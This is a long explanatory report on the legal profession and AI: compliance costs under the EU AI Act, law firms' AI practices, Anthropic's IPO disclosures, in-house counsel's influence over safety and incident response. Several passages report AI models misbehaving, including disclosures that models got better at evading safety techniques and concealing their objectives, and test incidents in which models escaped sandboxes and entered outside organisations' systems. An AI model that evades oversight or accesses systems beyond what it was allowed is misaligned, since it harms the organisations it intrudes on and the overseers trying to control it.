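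The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that costs would be about 34 per cent higher without harmonised standards, most of which are still missing. That estimate is probably far too low. It comes from a survey in which 40 per cent of respondents gave no figure. The average is 34 per cent only if those respondents are counted as expecting no increase. Without them, it is about 57 per cent.

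The 2021 estimate also left out the cost of a quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) puts the cost of setting one up at hundreds of thousands of euros, and reports that Commission staff said most companies making AI already had one. A hotel group doesn't make AI, so it would probably have to set one up. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association, cites Commission analysis that a small or medium-sized developer could pay up to €319,000 at first and €150,000 a year afterwards. The association wants lighter rules and quotes the top of the range, but its figures may be closer than the Commission's average to the real cost for a company that becomes a provider by accident.

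### Building on privacy programmes

Privacy teams have primary responsibility for AI governance at 22 per cent of organisations, and legal and compliance teams at another 22 per cent, according to the IAPP's 2025 report on the profession. IT departments follow at 17 per cent. The privacy share is probably too high, because privacy professionals are likely overrepresented among people who answer IAPP surveys.

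Privacy teams have a head start because they already keep a list of systems that process personal data, assess the riskier ones and review suppliers. Many add questions about AI to their existing forms. Where privacy teams led the work, 67 per cent of respondents were confident that they could comply with the AI Act, significantly more than elsewhere. But they answered before the Act was in force, so their confidence is weak evidence that they would comply.

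Privacy forms can also miss risky AI systems, because only personal data triggers them. The hotel group's ranking tool would come up for review because CVs contain personal data. Software that helps run an electricity grid can be high-risk without processing any personal data, so it can escape a privacy review. So can an AI agent with permission to change a company's code or move its money, which may do serious damage without using customer records.

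Giving AI governance to a company's data protection officer can create a conflict of interest. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the officer cannot also have tasks that involve deciding why and how the company processes personal data. For example, an officer who chose a hiring tool and then checked whether it was lawful would be reviewing their own decision.

### Does a compulsory compliance officer change conduct?

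The AI Act doesn't require companies to appoint an AI compliance officer, but the GDPR has required many organisations to appoint a data protection officer since 2018. Those organisations' experience is the closest available test of whether requiring such an officer changes what a company does.

Article 37 of the GDPR requires a data protection officer at public bodies and at companies whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data. To protect the officer's independence, Article 38 bars the company from telling the officer how to do the job, or dismissing or penalising them for doing it. The officer reports to the highest level of management, and the company must provide resources and involve the officer early. Under Article 39, the officer advises the company, monitors its compliance and deals with the regulator, among other tasks, but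 cannot stop a project.

Twenty-five European data protection authorities reviewed the role of data protection officers in 2023 and received more than 17,000 responses. Most officers said they had the skills they needed and nobody instructed them on how to do their job. The authorities also found that some officers had too few resources, conflicting duties or no direct line to top management. The results on the officers' position were encouraging, but the review did not measure whether companies obeyed the law. People answering a regulator also have a reason to describe their employer favourably.

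noyb, an Austrian privacy group that brings cases against technology companies, asked more directly about compliance. It surveyed more than 1,000 data protection professionals, and about 74 per cent said that an inspector would find relevant violations at an average company. noyb campaigns for tougher enforcement, and people frustrated with their employers may have been keener to answer. Even so, these respondents worked in the field and had little to gain from saying that it was failing.

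The two surveys are compatible, because a company can ignore an officer who is qualified and independent. Neither survey compares similar companies with and without an officer, so they cannot show how much having one improves conduct.

Many practitioners reply that such findings hold the officer to the wrong standard. Under the GDPR, the officer's job is to advise and monitor, while the company makes the decisions and remains responsible for them. On this view, violations show that managers chose to take the risk and that regulators, whose enforcement has often been weak, let them. This is the right reading of Article 39, but it also means that having an officer does not change conduct much unless managers have another reason to listen, such as a likely fine or a customer who might leave. An AI compliance lawyer is in a similar position but can also point to a specific duty to stop, because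 Article 26 of the AI Act requires a deployer to suspend a system it has reason to think presents a risk.

### Ordinary harms and catastrophic ones

Compliance work is well suited to ordinary harms such as an unfair rejection, a leak of personal data or a wrong decision about a loan. The company using the system makes many of the important decisions, including whether to buy it, whom to use it on and when to switch it off. The lawyer probably has the most influence before the contract is signed, when the company can still easily refuse a bad tool. The high-risk duties do not yet apply, so there is no record of how well they work, but experience with data protection officers suggests that much will depend on enforcement.

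The same lawyer can do much less about catastrophic harms. A pandemic that someone designs with an AI model's help, or a model that escapes its developer's control, would result mainly from how the developer trained, tested and secured the model. A hotel group's inventory does not affect any of that. Its lawyers can limit what AI agents may do inside the company's systems and make sure someone can stop them, which would contain some accidents. Very large customers, such as banks and governments, could demand evidence of safety testing before they buy, but a hotel group has too little bargaining power to change how a frontier model is built.

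The rules on catastrophic risk therefore apply to the developers themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers who follow the EU's code for general-purpose models must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The support and monitoring roles resemble a data protection officer's job, but the code adds named owners for the risks so that responsibility does not rest only with advisers.

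## What do law firms do for AI developers and the companies that use AI?

Companies hire outside law firms for work that is too large or too specialised for their own legal departments, such as a major lawsuit, a stock market listing or a dispute with a regulator. Firms usually assign AI work to a group of lawyers from several departments, because a single product can raise questions of privacy, copyright, trade controls and company law.

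Latham & Watkins, one of the largest US firms, set up an AI Task Force in March 2023. By 2024 it included more than 150 lawyers from 30 practice areas, and the firm counted more than 2,000 matters involving AI since 2022. According to Legal 500, a directory that ranks law firms, the leader of Latham's London AI team also works on data and technology deals, and other senior members specialise in privacy and EU copyright.

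DLA Piper, another international firm, has data scientists work with its lawyers. Danny Tobey, who co-chairs its AI practice, told Roll Call (2024) that a true AI practice needs "legal and computational understanding". Its services include *legal red teaming*, in which lawyers and data scientists try to make a client's system produce unlawful results, such as a biased decision. In *Artificial intelligence on a global scale*, the firm also offers to help clients influence new rules.

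In *Artificial Intelligence & Advanced Automation*, Paul Hastings divides its clients into frontier labs, investors, companies that adopt AI and builders of data centres. These descriptions are advertisements, and they use "AI" broadly. A firm can count a data centre lease as AI work even if the work doesn't involve any statute about AI.

### What developers and deployers buy

AI developers need help with regulatory filings, financing, disputes with governments and, above all, lawsuits. Morrison Foerster represents OpenAI in a third of its federal cases, more than any other firm, according to Bloomberg Tax. It holds that position largely because it bought Durie Tangri, a small copyright firm, in 2023. The two firms began talks in autumn 2022, around the time the first copyright suits over generative AI reached the courts. Latham also defends OpenAI against copyright claims, according to the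 legal directory Chambers. Munger, Tolles & Olson represents OpenAI against xAI's claim that OpenAI stole its trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

Investors in AI developers hire their own lawyers. Morgan Lewis advised GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, which led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February (Morgan Lewis, 2026). Most of this work is ordinary corporate law, though the lawyers have to understand what an AI company owns and who might sue it.

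Companies that use AI mostly hire law firms to negotiate contract terms, assess risks and respond to regulators. DLA Piper advises Walmart on its use of AI across the company, according to Chambers. Paul Hastings designs AI governance programmes for large banks, insurers and healthcare companies. The hotel group with the CV-ranking tool might hire such a firm to review its impact assessment, negotiate with the vendor and respond if a data protection authority opened an inquiry.

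### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic's stock market listing shows how much legal work one transaction can involve. OODA Loop's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races OpenAI to go public* reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had chosen Wilson Sonsini, a Silicon Valley firm. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent a confidential draft of its registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. It filed the statement publicly on 26 October.

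Five law firms worked on Anthropic's IPO, according to Bar & Bench's *Which law firms are advising on Anthropic's IPO?* (2026). Wilson Sonsini represented Anthropic. Freshfields represented the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Orrick advised Anthropic on executive pay and equity, Cravath advised the co-founders on governance, and Cleary Gottlieb advised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission.

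The founders and the trust had reason to want separate lawyers, because the share structure divides power between them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect a majority of the directors, while a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally.

In an offering like this, the company's lawyers draft the prospectus, check its claims with managers and engineers, and answer the SEC's questions. The underwriters' lawyers test those claims independently. Investors can sue the company over a material falsehood in the prospectus even if it was an honest mistake, and they can sue the underwriters unless they investigated with reasonable care. Freshfields' clients therefore had their own reason to ask Anthropic for evidence.

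US rules also require a company to describe the main risks to investors. Anthropic's description fills about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In the table below, the governance entry comes from Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* and the others from Nolan. The right-hand column gives a drafting problem that each risk creates.

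| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | Problem for the lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | How strongly to word a danger whose probability nobody can measure |
| Misaligned models | Its models write much of its code and do more and more of its safety research, so their misbehaviour could undermine both | How much to reveal about known failures |
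| Insurance | The whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe | How to describe the company's cover without implying that it is enough |
| The Pentagon | A dispute now in the courts could harm its reputation however it ends | How to describe a live case without weakening it |
| Governance | Voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers | How to explain at least five classes of shares clearly |

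When a company tells investors that something "could" happen, its lawyers have to check whether it already has. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Anthropic presented one risk as a fact when it told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

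Nolan suggests that no company going public has ever published wilder risk disclosures than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and downplayed the danger to sound like a normal company. Both have a point. The warning is extraordinary for a prospectus, but mild compared with the public estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity. The word "could" in the warning is consistent with both that estimate and a far lower one. Once a warning is specific enough to defeat a claim that the company hid the risk, the company's lawyers have little reason to make it more alarming.

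The wording may still spread, because securities lawyers normally study the closest earlier prospectus before they draft their own. Cooley and Wachtell are working on OpenAI's listing, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

### A junior lawyer's path

A new associate usually joins a department such as litigation, corporate or privacy and takes on AI matters there. At some firms a staffing manager assigns the work, while at others associates approach the partners whose cases interest them. Associates who want AI work can volunteer for it, but they will still have to work for other partners in the department.

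How much AI law an associate practises depends on the department. An associate on a copyright case against OpenAI may work on little else for a year, though much of that time goes into sorting documents and researching procedure. An associate who works on loans for data centres may never need to read the EU AI Act. Privacy and regulatory associates probably get the broadest view of the rules, because they advise many clients on the same statutes.

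Firms also send associates on *secondment*, which means they work in a client's legal department for some months while remaining the firm's employees. The associate learns how the company makes decisions, and the client can try out a possible recruit. Firms publish little about secondments to AI developers, so it is hard to know how common they are.

Lawyers' moves from firms to companies are easier to trace. Three of the six Durie Tangri lawyers who went in-house had been associates at the firm. Lawyers also move between firms and government. Chambers quotes a client who values Maneesha Mithal, a Wilson Sonsini partner and former FTC official, for having "sat in a regulator's seat". An associate can also leave a firm for government, but the Model Rules generally bar a government lawyer from working on any matter that he or she handled personally and substantially in private practice, unless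 the agency consents.

Running a law firm's own AI tools is a separate career from advising clients. At least 16 large firms were hiring for more than 25 such jobs in mid-2026, some paying over $400,000 a year, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw’s $440,000 Problem* (2026). Job titles can mislead applicants. LawFuel's count includes Latham's vacancies for associate directors of "AI governance and innovation", although "AI governance" elsewhere usually means advising on the rules. DLA Piper uses the name "AI and data analytics" for its client practice and also for a careers page, *AI and Data Analytics*, which covers jobs working on the firm's own data and AI systems.

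### How conflicts of interest shape a career

One law firm can usually defend several AI developers, because competition between two companies does not by itself create a conflict of interest. But the firm cannot normally sue a developer it represents. OpenAI uses Morrison Foerster, Latham and Munger Tolles, so people with claims against it cannot normally hire many of the lawyers who best understand these cases. Large firms often ask clients to waive future conflicts, but a developer has little reason to let its own lawyers sue it over a death.

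Courts enforce conflict-of-interest rules even against very large firms. Quinn Emanuel defended Bright Data, which collects data from websites, against Meta. It then tried to represent X, Elon Musk's social network, in a similar suit against Bright Data. Judge William Alsup disqualified the whole firm in 2024. He ruled that walling off the lawyers involved would not help, because "Quinn is Quinn" (Williams, 2024). Such disputes matter to AI developers, which pay millions of dollars for scraped data, according to Techdirt's *Elon Loses His Favorite Law Firm In Data Scraping Case*.

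Law firms also face conflicts of interest outside litigation. Three of the biggest firms in Texas advise both electricity utilities and the data-centre developers that strain the grid, and may have to choose between them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Caught in AI vs. Utility Conflicts* (2026). An associate who specialises in advising one group could lose much of their work if the firm chose the other.

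Lawyers who leave a firm are still bound by the rules on former clients. A hypothetical associate in San Francisco spends three years defending a developer against families who blame its chatbot for a death. She reads internal safety tests and prepares engineers to testify. She now wants to join a firm that represents injured users, such as Edelson, which filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI.

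If a lawyer discusses a job with a firm that is suing her client, the discussion alone can create a conflict of interest, so she may have to tell her client or stop working on the case.

After the move, she cannot join any of the cases she worked on, or a *substantially related* one, unless the developer consents in writing. Another family's suit over the same chatbot would almost certainly be substantially related, because she knows how the developer tested it and what its engineers are likely to say. Colorado Lawyer, a bar journal, explains that the rule is meant to stop lawyers from later using a client's confidences against it. She also cannot attack her own work. The official comments published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes give the example of a lawyer who drafts a contract for one client and later tries to cancel it for another. If she wrote the chatbot's terms of use, she should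 not ask a court to strike them down.

She may sue the same developer over something unrelated, such as a billing dispute, if nothing confidential she learned would help her case. General knowledge of how a company works does not normally disqualify a lawyer, but knowledge of specific relevant facts does. She may also sue a different developer, and her experience would be valuable in that case. She must still keep the first developer's information confidential, although she may use what has become generally known, as Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V* explains.

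The hardest problem is that her conflict of interest normally extends to everyone at her new firm. The Model Rules let the firm *screen* her, which means keeping her away from the case and its files. California allows this only if she did not substantially participate in the earlier matter, and she worked on it for three years. The claimants' firm would therefore have to give up its cases against the developer, get the developer's consent or turn her down, even though her experience would make her especially useful to the injured users it represents.

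An associate who may later want to represent injured users should consider conflicts of interest before accepting work. Defending a developer in copyright cases would leave her freer to bring injury claims against it later than defending it in injury cases would, provided she learned nothing relevant to those claims. Advising companies that use AI would leave her freer still. Starting at a claimants' firm would avoid the problem, though it could bar her from later defending a developer against her former clients.

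### Do outside lawyers make AI safer?

The argument that they do rests largely on their influence over buyers. If a firm tells hundreds of deployers to demand bias tests, incident warnings and a right to stop using a faulty product, vendors have a commercial reason to agree. Firms reuse contract wording, so a better clause can spread through many contracts without a new law.

Law firms can reduce harm more directly by testing AI products. If a red team gets a health chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose a month before launch, the client can still fix it. DLA Piper reports that companies in life sciences, healthcare and retail have adopted its red-teaming method. That shows that companies will pay for such tests, but not how much harm the tests prevent. DLA Piper also offers the testing "under privilege", which can keep the results confidential. Confidentiality makes a company more willing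 to look for faults, but if it launches a product without fixing them, injured users may never learn that it knew about them.

Critics can reply that a lawyer may raise moral and social concerns, but the client can ignore them. Latham & Watkins advertises AI strategies that "fuel growth while limiting exposure", and a client quoted by Chambers praises one of the firm's partners for "deeply understanding our risk tolerance". A company can limit its legal exposure by making a chatbot safer, but it can also rewrite the terms of use, send disputes to private arbitration or promise less in its safety framework, all of which cost less than retraining a model.

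The objection is strongest for catastrophic harm. When a faulty hiring tool leads to a discrimination claim, the company pays, so advice that protects the company tends to protect applicants too. But a company can lose only what it owns, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Anthropic's warning about insurance shows the same gap. A lawyer who measures risk only by what the client might have to pay will give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

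Clients sometimes ask for more than legal protection. Outside lawyers can help build a check on a developer when the developer wants one, as Wilson Sonsini did when it advised Anthropic on creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Mowshowitz questions how strong that check is, because he reads the share terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

A financial interest in a client may also make outside lawyers less willing to press it. Bar & Bench reported that investment partnerships linked to Wilson Sonsini own less than 0.01 per cent of Anthropic. It also reported market estimates of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for the company's value, and at the top of that range the stake could be worth almost $200 million. Nothing suggests that the holding changed the firm's advice, but a developer's own lawyers are unlikely to be its toughest questioners. Lawyers have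 more reason to insist on answers when they act for an underwriter that could be liable for a false prospectus, or for a bank that will not buy a model without seeing the safety tests.

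## How much say do a frontier developer's own lawyers have over safety?

In-house counsel at a frontier developer can learn of a model's problems before any outside firm does, and can talk to the engineers while there is still time to make changes. They have little formal power, because they advise on what the law requires but managers make the decisions, and the law so far requires little about safety. They have the most influence where a statute makes a particular release, statement or failure to disclose unlawful.

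### The legal departments

OpenAI had roughly 90 lawyers among about 3,000 employees in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025). Che Chang, the general counsel, joined as its second lawyer in 2021. The department grew mostly in response to legal problems. OpenAI hired privacy lawyers after privacy regulators raised questions following the release of ChatGPT, and litigators in response to the copyright suits of 2023. Scrutiny of its partnership with Microsoft created a need for competition lawyers.

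In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s GC Chang Shares Insights from ‘Extremely Stressful’ Job* (2025), Chang said that OpenAI's legal team hires mostly senior people from technology companies, government, universities and law firms, because nobody has much time for training. It had also hired a couple of recent college graduates to analyse contracts, one of the few ways to join at a junior level.

Some of OpenAI's lawyers work inside the product and research divisions. Chang told Bloomberg Law that technical staff listen to them and that "we'll put our foot down when we need to". Neither interview includes an example of a release the lawyers stopped.

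Brian Israel has led Anthropic's lawyers since 2022, first as general counsel and now as chief legal officer. Jeffrey Bleich, a former US ambassador to Australia, became general counsel under him in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Taps New General Counsel Amid AI Firm’s Funding Push*, 2025). A year later Anthropic gave the job to Elena Leichty, an associate general counsel since 2023, and made Bleich an international special envoy (Hargreaves, *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role*, 2026). Leichty had run the commercial contracts team and had earlier spent almost six years at Google (杨, *Anthropic加速IPO筹备*, a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg). Both she and Bleich report to Israel, so the general counsel is the second most senior lawyer at Anthropic. Leichty's background suited a company two months away from publishing a prospectus, but it does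 not show how close she is to decisions about models.

Less is public about the lawyers at Google DeepMind and Meta. Both developers belong to large listed groups that earn most of their money from advertising, so the lawyers who advise on AI models share a department with many who don't work on those models.

Job advertisements give some idea of what these lawyers may decide. OpenAI advertised for a compliance counsel who would work with the safety and engineering teams to design controls and "escalation paths" for online safety and AI laws. The procedures were meant to let those teams "move quickly while managing risk responsibly". The listed duties do not include approving or blocking a launch.

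Another legal post has a more direct effect on people's safety. OpenAI's *Violence Risk & Legal Response Lead* (2026) sets the thresholds for telling the police about users who threaten violence, and advises on individual cases. The job pays $216,000 to $240,000 and requires at least 15 years' experience, much of it in assessing threats, but no law degree. It makes sense to put the post in the legal department because US law generally bars communications providers from volunteering users' messages to the government, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. A threshold that is too high leaves victims without a warning, but lowering it too far may send the police to someone who was only writing fiction.

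### Before a release

A product lawyer checks the release plan against the statutes. Under California's SB 53, the report on a new model is due by the day of deployment. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can put all this in its *system card*, the document that describes a model's abilities and test results, so the lawyer checks the card against the statute item by item. Giving a model to another company mainly for testing does not count as deployment, so no report is due at that stage.

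The lawyer also compares the company's published safety framework with what its teams actually did. If the framework promises an outside test that is unfinished on launch day, the company can delay the launch, release the model and break the law, or rewrite the framework. SB 53 allows material changes to the framework if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

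That option gives the lawyer less influence, since a manager who is told that a launch would breach the framework can ask to change the framework. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

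Counsel has a stronger legal basis to object when a published claim is untrue. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and prohibits large developers from misstating their compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a draft system card claims that a model showed no sign of deceiving its developer, the lawyer should ask which test could have detected deception and who ran it. The lawyer can also remove the legal risk by deleting the sentence, but then the public learns less. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain why as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

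Once a company sells shares to the public, its lawyers have to keep its safety documents consistent with its securities filings. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as the models get better at evading safety techniques. If a later system card expressed great confidence in the same measurements, shareholders' lawyers could quote it against the company.

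### The first 72 hours after an incident

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic's models entered the real systems of three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the test environments had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic stopped all such tests on Thursday 23 July 2026, when the first signs appeared, and confirmed the three incidents the next day. On Monday 27 July it notified the testing partner and tried to notify the three organisations, but could reach only two. It published its account on 30 July.

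Anthropic has not published its lawyers' advice. Any lawyer in their position would first order staff and the testing partner to preserve every log, because a lawsuit is foreseeable. The lawyer would also want the tests to stay off, since a second intrusion after Friday would be much harder to call an accident. The other decisions depend on several bodies of law.

| Decision | Law | Probable answer |
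| --- | --- | --- |
| Report to California? | SB 53 | No duty if nobody was hurt |
| Report to the EU's AI Office? | AI Act and code of practice | Depends on the severity and on whether the rules cover the model |
| Contact a data protection authority? | GDPR | Yes, within 72 hours, if the GDPR covers the data and people are at risk |
| Prepare for prosecution or a civil claim? | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking statute; negligence law | Yes, though no court has decided such a case |
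| Who pays? | Contract with the testing partner; insurance policies | Depends on the wording; notify insurers at once |
| File with the SEC? | Securities law | Not automatically, even for a listed developer |

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED reported that California's incident-reporting law, SB 53, "expressly excludes" that kind of evaluation. This overstates the exclusion, which applies only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. It is not clear that a test of hacking skill qualifies.

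The other categories in SB 53 require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Nobody was hurt in Anthropic's cases, and the company found no attempt at concealment, so it probably had no duty to tell the state. The 72-hour deadlines that New York and Illinois introduce in January 2027 will not apply to similar incidents if they also fall outside those states' definitions.

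In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose models gives signatories, including Anthropic, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Counsel would have to judge how serious this breach was and whether the duty covers an unreleased research model. Under the GDPR, the organisation whose database the model entered is normally responsible for notifying the authority, but a developer that now holds a copy of the data may have a duty of its own. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had stayed silent out of legal caution, they would have remained exposed, unable to meet their notification deadline or know to change their passwords.

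Criminal liability is less certain. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a note from the law firm Ballard Spahr, argues that a developer could be liable under the CFAA for recklessness if it switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. The note cites an executive order of 2 June 2026 that directs the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases involving AI. It also cites *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program damaged computers without further direction from him.

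Their theory is weakest on intent, because the provision they rely on covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization". Recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas Anthropic thought its models could not reach any. The affected companies could more easily win a civil claim for negligence, which does not require proof of intent.

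The same note advises in-house counsel to document every decision to reduce safeguards before anyone acts on it, including the risk assessment, the containment measures and the names of those who approved it. This is meant as a defence against claims of recklessness, but it could also prevent accidents. A person who has to sign a statement that a test environment has no internet access has a reason to check. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully validating the internet connections would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

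Counsel also has to decide how to investigate. Showing a privileged memo to outsiders can end its protection, so counsel usually keeps the engineers' factual review separate from the legal advice. Anthropic later agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and to let employees share confidential information with it. Anthropic need not lose its privilege by doing so, as long as it withholds the legal memos.

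Lawyers and safety teams probably disagree most over public statements. In its July account, Anthropic said that several precautions "could have prevented these incidents", which a claimant could quote in court. A lawyer concerned only with liability would have cut that sentence, so either Anthropic's lawyers did not object or someone overruled them.

Anthropic's lawyers had more reason to challenge the July account's claim that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models believed they were in a simulation. In September, after more analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about their beliefs. It had also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. SB 53's good-faith exemption probably covers the original claim,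 if the prohibition applies to it at all, but would not cover the same claim if Anthropic repeated it after the September analysis. On the Monday, counsel could safely have approved a statement that the models *wrote* that they were in a simulation.

The consequences can last for months. Members of a US Senate subcommittee sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, questions about the Hugging Face breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Ruberry (2026), in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*, reported that by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its models. Such a notice can both protect the recipient and help it sue.

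The SEC requires listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the rule covers only incidents on the company's own information systems. If a listed developer's model breaks into another listed company's systems, that company may have to file while the developer does not. The developer's counsel should still stop employees who know about the incident from trading the developer's shares.

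### Cases where lawyers approved, objected or concealed

The best-known story about OpenAI's lawyers and a safety review comes from Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal. In March 2025 she described evidence gathered by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, before the board dismissed Altman in 2023. According to her account, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review by a safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who denied it. The evidence should be treated with some caution because it came from people who wanted Altman removed. If it is accurate, the lawyers had not waived the review, but it was nearly skipped because a claim of legal clearance was passed on by word of mouth. Requiring legal clearance in writing would make this less likely.

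Legal approval at Meta did not keep out content that the company would not defend in public. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules for chatbots allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and that legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, along with the chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Reuters did not report what the lawyers had advised. They may have objected and been overruled, or found no statute that the rules broke.

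In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court found evidence that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "block" or "button up" findings about social media's harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability. She applied the crime-fraud exception to privilege and ordered Meta to hand over documents that the District wanted for its lawsuit over that harm. Meta replied that the exchanges were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings.

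The ruling covered only access to the documents, so the District still had to prove its case. The case concerned social media research, but AI developers' lawyers face the same temptation to advise against recording results whenever an internal test finds something alarming. That advice makes the product more dangerous, because engineers cannot fix problems that nobody records, and it may not protect the company either, as Meta discovered.

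No case of in-house counsel stopping a frontier model is equally well documented. The changes at OpenAI that Bloomberg Law describes came after outside pressure. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there in March 2023. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it resembled hers. When OpenAI launched the video app Sora 2 in 2025, it required copyright owners to opt out if they did not want their characters to appear. Film studios protested, and three days later Altman said owners would have to opt in instead. Chang called the process before the launch "thoughtful" and said OpenAI had consulted rights holders. OpenAI was already defending several copyright suits, so its lawyers must have seen the risk and either accepted it or lost the argument.

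This record probably makes lawyers look less useful than they are, because leaks and lawsuits mostly reveal the cases that went badly. If a lawyer persuades a manager to delay a launch, the conversation stays confidential and nothing newsworthy happens.

### What an overruled lawyer can do

A lawyer can always refuse to take part in a crime or fraud. If a manager wants a system card to report a test that never happened, the lawyer must not help write it, and must resign if continuing to work on it would break the law or the professional rules. Refusing carries more weight now that state law prohibits false safety statements, because the lawyer can point to a specific provision.

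Lawyers have a harder time acting when the company's conduct is dangerous but its documents are accurate. Suppose a manager decides to release a model without the outside test that the company's framework promises. Model Rule 1.13 requires the lawyer to go over the manager's head, if necessary to the board, only if the breach is likely to cause the company substantial injury, and the state fines are trivial for a large developer. The lawyer would have to argue that lawsuits, lost customers or a regulator's reaction could cost far more.

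Anthropic's board might be more receptive than most to a lawyer's safety concerns. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who can generally elect most of the directors, are supposed to have no financial stake. The company's lawyers can therefore present a safety failure as a possible breach of the directors' duties. However, the directors have a great deal of discretion in how they balance these interests, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a sizeable holding can sue to enforce the duty to do so.

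If the board refuses to act, the lawyer can rarely go public. Model Rule 1.6 allows disclosure to prevent "reasonably certain" death or serious injury, but that standard is much easier to meet when a client has poisoned a water supply than when it plans to release a risky AI model. A lawyer who thinks a release has a 5 per cent chance of killing thousands of people probably can't disclose that. California's exception is narrower still. It covers only criminal acts, and releasing an undertested model is not usually a crime. Even when the California exception applies, the lawyer must first, where reasonable, try to dissuade the client and warn them of the disclosure. A California lawyer who can't persuade the client to stop a lawful but dangerous release can resign, but must keep the reasons secret. This duty comes from the profession's rules, so it would remain even if a developer dropped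 every restriction in its exit agreements.

SEC rules give another route to lawyers who work on securities filings for listed companies or for companies that have filed publicly to sell shares. A lawyer who finds credible evidence of a material breach of securities law or of the directors' duties must report it to the chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must investigate. If no appropriate response follows within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the board's audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board.

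The rules also allow the lawyer to inform the SEC without the company's consent if necessary to prevent a material breach likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. The SEC holds that its rules override stricter state ones, but it is unsettled whether that would protect a California lawyer from state discipline. If it would, a lawyer at a listed developer could tell the SEC that a filing misled investors about a failed safety test, but in most cases could not warn the people the model might harm.

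## What does litigation over copyright and chatbot harm involve, and has it changed what AI companies do?

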